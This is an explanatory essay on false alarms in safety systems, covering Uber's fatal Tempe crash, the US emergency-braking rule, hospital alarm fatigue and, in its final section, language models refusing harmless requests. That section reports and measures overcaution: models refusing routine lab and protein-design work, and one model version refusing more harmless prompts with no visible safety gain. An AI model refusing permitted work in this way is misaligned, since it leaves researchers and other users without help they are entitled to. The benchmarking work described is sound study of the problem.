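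When the software finally recognised an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert her when this delay began. Uber called the rule "action suppression", and it applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its self-driving cars were in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The count does not separate rear-end crashes that followed unnecessary braking from the rest.

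Another rule made the one-second delay more harmful. When the delay ended, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. At 44 mph a car travels about 20 m in a second, so the delay could make a collision unavoidable, and the software would then not brake hard.

In Tempe, however, the late recognition of the emergency and the gentle onset of braking probably did more damage than the extra second of delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once, within the 5 m/s³ limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These are rough estimates.

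### The other two safeguards

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber deactivated it whenever the car drove itself. Uber did this because the two systems could interfere with each other, not because of false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and begun braking 1.4 s before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research in which a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot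 before hitting it.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. Uber required her to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

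Uber had reasons to doubt the human operator as a safeguard. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. In autumn 2017 it nonetheless cut the crew of each car from two people to one. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as failures become rarer. Suppressing false alarms may have added to the problem, because operators have less reason to watch a car that rarely brakes unnecessarily.

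NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not list the one-second delay as a cause or contributing factor. The investigators accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but they objected to combining it with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and to switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

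Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with these changes:

- It removed the delay, after first testing shorter ones.
- It let the car brake hard to soften a collision as well as to prevent one.
- It kept an object's previous positions when the classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on.
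- It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed the car can wait to brake until an obstacle is about 0.6 s away, compared with 1.1 s at the 45 mph Uber had previously allowed, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

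The changes to prediction probably mattered most. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to make an emergency stop unnecessary. Uber had used the delay to cope with unreliable predictions, and better predictions reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

### A rule that forbids contact

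The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, is nearly the opposite of Uber's approach. Under the version NHTSA issued in May 2024, new cars and light trucks must avoid all contact with the vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) if the driver doesn't brake, and up to 100 km/h (62 mph) if the driver brakes too weakly. They must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. Outside the tests, the system must work at up to 145 km/h (90 mph) for vehicles and 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians.

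This is far stricter than what manufacturers had promised voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have now fitted emergency braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. To qualify, a system only has to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better.

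The rule also has two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking in either test. These tests check for two well-known errors, but they can't show that false activations are rare. A manufacturer would need about 300,000 km of driving without a false activation to be 95% confident that they happen less than once every 100,000 km.

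NHTSA estimates that its automatic emergency braking rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, for about $354 million a year. Most of that pays for software, since only about 5% of vehicles need an extra radar. The cost per life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life, is between $550,000 and $680,000. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.6 million, so the rule would be worthwhile even if the benefits were a tenth of the estimate.

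Manufacturers objected that avoiding all contact at these speeds would force the system to brake earlier and so cause false activations. Honda and Nissan argued that the tests ignored the option of steering around the obstacle. Honda gave the example of a road that curves left past a car parked on the right, where the parked car is briefly straight ahead. Bosch, a supplier, reported difficulty combining data from several sensors quickly enough at around 75 km/h.

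They proposed two main alternatives. Mitsubishi wanted to allow contact at low speed, such as 10 km/h. That would barely help with false activations. A car that slows from 80 to 10 km/h at 9 m/s² needs only about 0.4 m less braking distance than one that stops completely, so it could start braking just 0.02 s later. Others wanted the faster tests to require only a reduction in speed. If a car had to slow from 80 to 40 km/h, it could wait about 0.3 s longer, long enough for most of the swerves in the earlier example. The objection is therefore much stronger against the test speeds than against the ban on contact itself.

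NHTSA also distinguished the two issues. It replied that a well-designed system could detect the shape of the road and would not brake for Honda's parked car. It had tested six cars from the 2023 model year, and one avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every type of test, though in only two of five runs of the hardest. Supporters of the rule added that the tests take place in nearly ideal conditions, so a car needs some performance in reserve for real roads. NHTSA's answer on false activations was mostly a prediction about good engineering, and none of this measures how often a car that passes the tests would brake unnecessarily.

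### The proposed delay to 2031

According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), manufacturers then petitioned for changes, but in November 2024 the regulator left the rule largely as it was. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

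On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change, although its headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

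Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, partly because 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. But the 2025 tests suggest that many of those systems can't yet meet the new standard. The *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would write a September 2029 deadline into law.

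### Why drivers leave it on

Automatic emergency braking already halves front-to-rear crashes, and NHTSA cites an IIHS estimate that the pedestrian version cuts pedestrian crashes by 25–27%. These estimates date from 2020 and 2022 and may understate what newer cars can do.

IIHS notes that drivers can't turn the system off in many current designs, which may explain the 96% activation rate in the latest American dealership count. But the rate was already 93% in the study eight years earlier, so newer designs without an off switch can't explain much of it. Both figures also count a car as "on" if either the collision warning or the braking is active, so they may include some drivers who have disabled one of the two. The Which? survey found more British owners turning emergency braking off, but it included those who do so only sometimes.

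A better explanation is that the system rarely acts. A driver may go years without an automatic stop, but can set off a lane warning several times on one trip. The German truck drivers turned off lane keeping far more often than emergency braking, which supports this explanation. The same people made both choices, so a general dislike of safety systems can't explain the difference.

The benefit of automatic emergency braking is probably also easier to see than that of a lane warning. Rear-end crashes made up about a third of all US crashes in 2019, and many are minor, so drivers are likely to have had one or to know someone who has. When a car stops just short of another bumper, its driver has an obvious reason to leave the system on. A lane warning rarely gives such clear proof, because the driver might have corrected the drift anyway. The activation figures don't test this explanation.

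FMVSS 127 would stop most American drivers from turning off automatic emergency braking by banning any control whose only purpose is to do so. Police vehicles are exempt, and a manufacturer may still disable the system in a mode such as towing. The ban would protect people from a driver's hasty decision to turn the system off after one false activation. But a driver whose car brakes for no reason every week could only have it repaired or replace it. Regulators could no longer learn about false braking from how many drivers keep the system on, and would have to rely on complaints, crash records and data from the cars.

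## Hospital monitor alarms

Drivers probably leave automatic emergency braking on because it rarely acts. Hospital monitors sound alarms far more often, in some intensive care units every few minutes at each bed. Nurses who hear alarms all day can stop noticing them or respond late, a problem called alarm fatigue. Hospitals have tried many ways to reduce the number of alarms, but only some hospitals checked what happened to patients.

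### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor picks up the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the patient's chest. The recording is an electrocardiogram (ECG), and combining the electrodes in different ways gives several views of each heartbeat, or leads. Other sensors measure breathing, blood pressure and the oxygen in the blood. The monitor raises three kinds of alarm:

- A parameter alarm means that one measurement, such as heart rate, has been outside its limits for a few seconds.
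- An arrhythmia alarm means that the software has recognised an abnormal heart rhythm.
- A technical alarm means that something is wrong with the equipment, such as a loose electrode.

Hospitals set default alarm limits for a whole unit, and nurses can adjust them for each patient. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) lists the defaults of one American intensive care unit. Its monitors sounded when a patient's heart rate was below 50 or above 120 beats a minute, breathing rate was below 8 or above 30 breaths a minute, or oxygen saturation was below 88%. Each limit applies to a single measurement, regardless of the others or of what is normal for the patient. A patient with a steady heart rate of 125 would set off the alarm repeatedly.

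Movement also causes false alarms. Brushing teeth can shake the electrodes so rapidly and regularly that the ECG looks like a dangerous arrhythmia, and some monitors sound an alarm when a patient coughs or turns over.

Manufacturers told Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm-related deaths for The Boston Globe, that they make monitors sensitive because neither they nor hospital staff want to miss a real crisis. Roger Mark, who heads a physiology laboratory at MIT, said that a manufacturer can be sued if its monitor misses an emergency, but that the nurse gets the blame if a patient dies after the nurse ignores a beep. Manufacturers therefore have a much stronger incentive to avoid missed emergencies than to avoid false alarms.

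### 2.5 million alarms in a month

The most detailed count comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Barbara Drew and her colleagues stored every alarm and signal from five adult intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, throughout March 2013. They published the results in 2014. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients: 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms, 791,632 technical alarms and 612,927 parameter alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

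The researchers then checked all 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types that the hospital considered important enough to make audible. Four nurse scientists with doctoral training reviewed the alarms after completing a ten-week ECG course and a three-hour certification. For each alarm, they applied written criteria to ten seconds of all seven ECG leads and any blood pressure and oxygen signals. For example, they judged a stopped-heart alarm false if any lead still showed a heartbeat. Two annotators rated each alarm in a random sample of 300 and agreed on 95% of them.

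They found 11,251 of the alarms false, or 88.8%. The share varied widely by type:

| Alarm | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast beats from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
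| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (similar beats at 50–100 a minute) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (similar beats at 50 a minute or fewer) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient accounted for 5,725 of the alarms, so the overall false-alarm rate of 88.8% is less typical than it looks. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. UCSF's press release *Hospital Logs Staggering 2.5 Million Alarms in Just a Month* wrongly applies the overall rate to all 1.15 million arrhythmia alarms, though the researchers had checked only about 1% of them.

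Bad electrode contact explains few of the false alarms, since the annotators rated the signal as poor in only 9% of them. More often, the software used too few leads. In the patient with 5,725 alarms, the heartbeats were small in most leads but large enough to detect in one, and the monitor kept failing to count them. Across all patients, at least one lead clearly showed a heartbeat during more than 90% of the false asystole and pause alarms.

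Caution is partly to blame for these false alarms. The American standard requires monitors to ignore waves smaller than 0.15 millivolts, so that they don't count faint activity in the upper chambers as a heartbeat when the lower chambers have stopped. Some manufacturers' monitors ignore anything below about 0.5 millivolts, which adds protection against that error but makes them miss real heartbeats. Checking all the leads could prevent many of the false alarms, probably with little loss of protection.

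Many correct alarms were also a nuisance. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 alarms were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Another patient had a long-standing irregular rhythm and a heart rate just above the limit of 130. Because nobody had adjusted the settings, the monitor reported both more than 30,000 times in six days, about 211 times an hour.

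### What the often-quoted 99% measures

Articles about alarm fatigue often quote very high percentages of false or unhelpful alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review from August 2026, reports that about 72% to 99% of alarms are non-actionable or clinically irrelevant. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, from the same year, reports that 85–99% of arrhythmia alerts in intensive care are false positives. The first range includes nuisance alarms, while the second is presented as counting only false ones.

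The share of alarms that are true can be much larger than the share that are actionable. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) combined false and nuisance alarms because the 24 observational studies they reviewed measured false alarms so differently. They counted an alarm as actionable if it called for special attention or treatment. By that measure, only 0.3% of UCSF's ventricular tachycardia alarms were actionable, although 13% were true.

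The share of alarms that are actionable also varies by setting. Paine and colleagues report a range of under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and 20% to 36% on adult wards. The usual figure of "74% to 99% non-actionable" therefore fits intensive care but overstates the problem on wards. The most urgent alarms tend to be false less often. Mark found that 43% of crisis alarms were false in the records of 447 intensive care patients at another Boston hospital.

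Twenty-three of the 24 studies each took place in a single hospital, and only four studies met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias. These percentages don't measure how many emergencies the monitors missed. Nor do they show that the other alarms were worthless, since a nurse may have to check many harmless alarms to catch one emergency.

### How nurses respond

Nurses respond more slowly when there are more alarms, but the measured effect is modest. Paine and colleagues found only two studies that tested this. On an adult ward, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds for the rest, but exposure to false alarms made no difference. In a paediatric intensive care unit and ward, response times rose with the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Neither study can fully separate fatigue from workload, because a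 nurse with many alarms also has more to do.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller effect in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median for high-severity alarms, while about five extra an hour added one second for low-severity alarms. But a quarter of the low-severity alarms went unconfirmed for nearly 15 minutes or longer. If a patient is deteriorating, those delays matter far more than an extra second on the median.

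Hospital engineers told the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, that staff had disconnected monitor speakers, taped over them and turned down the volume. Kowalczyk describes a case in which an intensive care monitor was set at 40% of full volume and nobody responded to an arrhythmia alarm for 40 minutes before the patient died.

Kowalczyk, with help from ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical devices, found 216 deaths between January 2005 and June 2010 for which US reports mentioned a problem with a monitor alarm. In 49 cases, the hospital said there had been no warning, but the manufacturer found that the monitor had worked. In 25 cases, staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. In 40, the alarm never sounded, usually because staff had not turned the monitor on or had set it up wrongly. The manufacturers found a malfunction or design flaw in only eight cases,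 though they had an interest in blaming users.

The total comes from ECRI's search of a federal database for the words "death", "alarm" and "monitor", so it is not a count of deaths from alarm fatigue. Kowalczyk, who describes the search in her account of the investigation, says that the reports are often incomplete and that most experts she spoke to thought alarm-related deaths were heavily under-reported. Pennsylvania, which has better records, had 35 deaths related to monitor alarms from mid-2004 onwards, and nine of them involved alarm fatigue.

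Nurses can also adjust the alarm limits to suit the patient. Sensible adjustments prevent nuisance alarms and are not a form of disuse. But *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff changed the heart-rate limits for only half of patients, and that these changes were typically "reactive, ineffective, and too late".

### The death at Massachusetts General Hospital

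In January 2010 an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while waiting for a permanent pacemaker. His heart rate fell for about 20 minutes before his heart stopped. The monitor sounded lower-level alarms at the nurses' station, and three hallway signs displayed warnings, but none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing or seeing them. Someone had turned off the separate crisis alarm at his bedside. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010).

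WBUR's *A Death Spurs Action at MGH* (2010) describes the alarm as "inadvertently left off", but state investigators did not say why it was off. So the case clearly shows that nurses failed to notice alarms, but not that a nurse turned one off out of annoyance. *Alarm Fatigue Lawsuit Over Cardiac Monitor Settled* (Kowalczyk, 2011) reports that the family settled with the hospital for $850,000.

The hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. This would have kept the crisis alarm on, but it did not reduce the constant beeping that had made the nurses stop listening. The hospital also installed more speakers and hired staff to watch the monitors. It reduced the number of alarms by making some monitors less sensitive to unimportant changes and tightening its rules on which patients need a monitor.

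Many safety experts wanted manufacturers to make critical alarms impossible to turn off anywhere. An industry working group led by Philips, a monitor manufacturer, rejected the idea because hospital staff objected. Once nurses are at the bedside treating an emergency, the alarm only makes their work harder. A temporary mute would meet that objection better than a permanent off switch.

The Joint Commission added alarm safety to its national goals in 2004 but dropped it a year later, believing that hospitals had largely solved the problem. In 2013 it announced a new goal, which gave hospitals until 2016 to write policies on managing alarms.

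Those requirements now appear in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) notes that the new chapter adds no requirements. Each hospital must identify its most important alarms, partly by considering which ones are unnecessary and add to alarm fatigue. It must also state in writing when staff may disable an alarm, and who may change its limits or set them to "off". Unlike the US braking rule, the goals therefore allow people to switch the system off under the hospital's written rules. The goals set no maximum number of alarms.

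### Fewer alarms, and what happened to patients

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of practical ways to reduce alarms, and only five of them measured patient safety. These are the clearest results:

| Change | Fall in alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90%, randomised trial in a recovery room | 61% | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6% of patients, against 2% |
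| New default settings at Boston Medical Center | 89% (audible) | No increase in adverse events |
| Several changes together on a children's ward | 78% | No missed emergencies |
| Disposable ECG wires, randomised trial | 29% (signal-failure alarms) | No adverse outcomes |
| New electrodes every day | 46% | Not measured |

Before Boston Medical Center changed its alarm settings, the 28 monitored patients in one cardiology unit set off more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, about 450 each. Staff turned off the sound for alarms they judged clinically insignificant, rather than making every alarm a little less sensitive. According to *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014), they also raised warnings that could precede a life-threatening arrhythmia to the crisis level, which requires an immediate response, and nurses tailored the limits to each patient.

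Audible alarms fell from 87,870 a week to roughly 9,700. America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014) reports that the share of nurses who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%. No incident reports involving cardiac alarms followed, which is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, since a report depends on someone noticing the problem and writing it down. The UCSF researchers questioned one change, which gave accelerated ventricular rhythm a crisis alarm although guidelines recommend no treatment for it.

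Lowering the oxygen limit is the only change in the table with a measured harm. It eliminated most of the alarms, but three times as many patients had low oxygen for over a minute. The trial compared patients in one recovery room, so the same nurses presumably cared for both groups. If fewer alarms made the nurses more alert, both groups would have benefited, and the trial could not have detected the effect.

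A small change in the limit may be safer when the monitor also waits longer before sounding. Mammone tested this in two neuroscience intensive care units at UCSF (*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates*, 2014). Oxygen alarms fell in the unit with a lower limit and a longer delay but rose in the other. Mammone judged the change safe, though two units are too few to rule out a rare harm.

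The trial also tested better electrodes with daily skin preparation, which did not reduce technical alarms, critical arrhythmia alarms, or the share of arrhythmia alarms that were false. This result casts doubt on the 46% fall in the table, which came from a before-and-after study without a statistical test. It also fits UCSF's finding that poor signals cause few false arrhythmia alarms.

Ruppel and colleagues studied software that prompts nurses to adjust an alarm's limits after silencing it several times. The number of alarms it targeted fell by only 4.7%, and the researchers found no alarm-related deaths or resuscitations before or after its introduction. The share of nurses who had recently seen an urgent alarm go unanswered fell from 44% to 25%. But the software may not have caused the improvement, since 70% of nurses said they rarely or never saw the prompt. Only a third of the staff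 answered the second survey, and at least one of the researchers worked for the manufacturer.

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit that changed its default alarm settings and gave its nurses a training session. The new settings cut the targeted alarms by 24%, but the nurses' attitudes to alarms, alarm fatigue and practice did not improve. Perhaps the reduction was too small to notice when most of the remaining alarms still required no action.

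Hospitals can also stop monitoring patients who don't need it. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain. Their monitors produced 4.7 alarms an hour, but monitoring changed treatment for only 0.2% of the patients. When so few patients need a change in treatment, most alarms are bound to be unnecessary.

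Recent research has not settled which approach works best. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications, eight of them primary studies or project reports. Benefits varied, and the evidence did not show that combining measures works better than using one. They found little direct evidence on whether staff still detected patients' problems or whether the improvements lasted.

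### Machine-learning filters

A machine-learning filter rechecks an alarm using several signals at once, much as UCSF's annotators did. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) built one for ventricular tachycardia alarms. They used 5,037 recorded alarms from three US hospitals, and experts had judged 71% of those alarms false. The filter keeps each alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review.

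The user sets a limit, such as 5%, on the share of suppressed alarms that may be genuine. A statistical test on past alarms is then used to look for a filter setting that meets this limit with 95% confidence. On 482 test alarms, the filter suppressed 74.8% of the false ones (about 258) and 1.5% of the genuine ones (about 2).

The limit is easy to misread because it is a percentage of the suppressed alarms, not of the genuine ones. In a larger set of test runs with a 10% limit, 7% of the alarms the filter suppressed were genuine. Those 690 alarms were about one in six of the 4,323 genuine alarms. With a 5% limit, the filter suppressed 105 genuine alarms, or about 2%. Before choosing a limit, a hospital would need to know what share of genuine alarms the filter suppresses, as well as what share of suppressed alarms are genuine.

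The 95% confidence also assumes that the alarms are independent, but several alarms from one patient are not. A stricter check used separate data to choose the setting and to test it, and the 5% limit held in two of three runs. The researchers have tested the filter only on recordings, so nobody knows how nurses would respond to the alarms that remain.

### Could fewer alarms mean missed emergencies?

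Hospital staff and manufacturers fear that muting an alarm will cause someone to miss an emergency. The risk depends on which alarms a hospital mutes. None of UCSF's 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and the rhythm needs no treatment. UCSF silenced these alarms and expected to avoid more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, with little apparent risk.

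Delaying the alarm for ventricular tachycardia is riskier. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed 93% of the true alarms at UCSF. But all 12 episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, including three who had asked not to be resuscitated. Staff would have been alerted to those emergencies half a minute late. Waiting ten seconds would still have removed 85% of the true alarms, and staff would have been alerted 20 seconds sooner than with the longer delay.

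Most studies are too small to show that a change is safe. To be 95% confident that new settings make the monitors miss fewer than one emergency in 20, a hospital would have to observe about 60 emergencies without a miss. UCSF's five units had 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests in a month, so at that rate they would need between three and four months to observe 60. Boston's pilot covered only one unit for six weeks.

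But leaving the alarms as they are is also dangerous, as the death at Massachusetts General showed. The most hopeful result in the review by Paine and colleagues comes from a hospital that monitored the oxygen levels of every patient on a ward, using wide alarm limits and delays. Each patient set off only about four alarms a day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. This suggests that a monitor with few alarms can still protect patients, but it doesn't show that loosening an existing monitor's settings is safe, because the hospital had also extended its monitoring.

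## Language models that refuse harmless requests

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. The user then gets no answer, whereas a nurse interrupted by a false alarm on a hospital monitor can still carry on working. Developers accept some over-refusal because a model that answered everything would also help people who want to build weapons or write malware. But in tests from 2026, models that refused nearly all openly dangerous requests differed enormously in how much harmless work they refused.

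### Why models refuse harmless requests

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers teach it what to refuse by rewarding some answers and penalising others. If the penalty for a harmful answer is much larger than the penalty for a useless one, refusing pays even when harm is unlikely. Suppose a harmful answer costs L times as much as a needless refusal, and a request has a probability p of being harmful. Answering then costs pL on average and refusing costs 1 − p, so refusing is the better choice whenever:

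p > 1 / (1 + L)

If L is 99, the model should refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, including requests that are 98% likely to be harmless. In practice, L is implicit in the examples developers choose and in how human raters or other models score the answers.

The model also has to estimate p, and alarming words are an easy but unreliable clue because they also appear in harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them, and found that refusals followed the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it. Models refused a significant share of routine laboratory tasks but missed many dangerous ones whose hazard was hidden, for example in a protein structure file.

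Many assistants search for documents and read them before they answer, and alarming words in those documents can also lead them to refuse harmless requests. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, harmless questions along with a mixture of harmless and harmful documents. The model refused more often as the share of harmful documents rose.

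Sometimes the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask about a virus in the same words. A model that understands language better will stop refusing questions about how to kill a frozen program, but it still can't tell those two people apart without knowing more about them.

### Testing with harmless lookalikes

A model that refused everything would get the top score on a test that contained only dangerous requests, so researchers add harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

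In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, the first test designed to detect when models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless requests of ten types, including figures of speech and words with two meanings, and 200 dangerous requests for comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, now lists the test as saturated, meaning the test does little to separate the best models.

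*OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, used language models to turn dangerous prompts into harmless ones that still sounded dangerous. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones, and the researchers added 600 dangerous prompts as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Companies have since replaced most of those models, so the individual scores are out of date.

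*FORTRESS* (2025) paired each dangerous prompt with a similar harmless one. Its scores are out of date too, but they show the trade-off in mid-2025. On scales of 0 to 100, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for over-refusal, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4. OpenAI's o1 did well on both, with 22 and 5.

Measured refusal rates depend on which prompts the researchers pick. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the point where models switch from answering to refusing, and models refused these far more often than prompts from OR-Bench's general pool. The refusal rate in such a test therefore doesn't measure how often a model refuses requests in everyday use.

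### RefusalBench and the 3% to 91% spread

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design, where scientists have begun to use language models to run chains of specialised programs. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name tests questions about documents.) The 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set applies the same task to a harmless human protein, a "borderline" protein from a dangerous germ, and a "dual-use" protein, which is a toxin or comes from an organism under the tightest controls. In one set, the model has to plan a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

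The researchers sent each prompt five times, and for most models three other AI models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. They also wrote 15 control prompts with an openly harmful aim and no stated medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of these. The researchers' company, Applied Scientific, later added a ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, to its online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, with two of the three judges replaced.

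| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
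| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

J (Youden's J) is the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0.

The paper's main version of J counts the dual-use prompts as the dangerous ones, while the leaderboard's version counts the 15 openly harmful prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 on the first and 0.92 on the second, so it looks poor on one and excellent on the other. Which version is right depends on whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. The researchers kept a legitimate research context in these prompts, and a molecule that binds to a toxin could become an antidote. Someone developing treatments would prefer Gemini's behaviour, while someone who thinks any detailed help with a listed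 toxin is too risky would prefer Claude's.

Gemini gave hedged, partial answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts and full answers to 16%. Weidener and colleagues have not yet checked whether the partial answers contained anything that would help an attacker.

The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is the clearest example of added caution with no visible safety benefit. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, of which 21 were harmless and two were borderline. No prompt changed from refused to answered. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and openly harmful prompt, so the benchmark could not show an improvement. The benchmark also did not include the tricks that attackers use to get around refusals, which Opus 4.7 might resist better. Opus 4.8 then refused fewer harmless prompts and still refused every dual-use one.

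Claude's refusals depended on more than alarming words. With harmless human proteins, the four Claude models in the paper refused 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. These refusals were generally more common when the result would be easier to put to use. The models refused every task involving dual-use proteins. Changing the instructions before the prompt, including using a version that described the user as a credentialed researcher, changed the overall refusal rate of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points.

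These figures describe the services customers use, not just the models. On the openly harmful prompts, all of Anthropic's refusals came from a content filter rather than the model's own reply.

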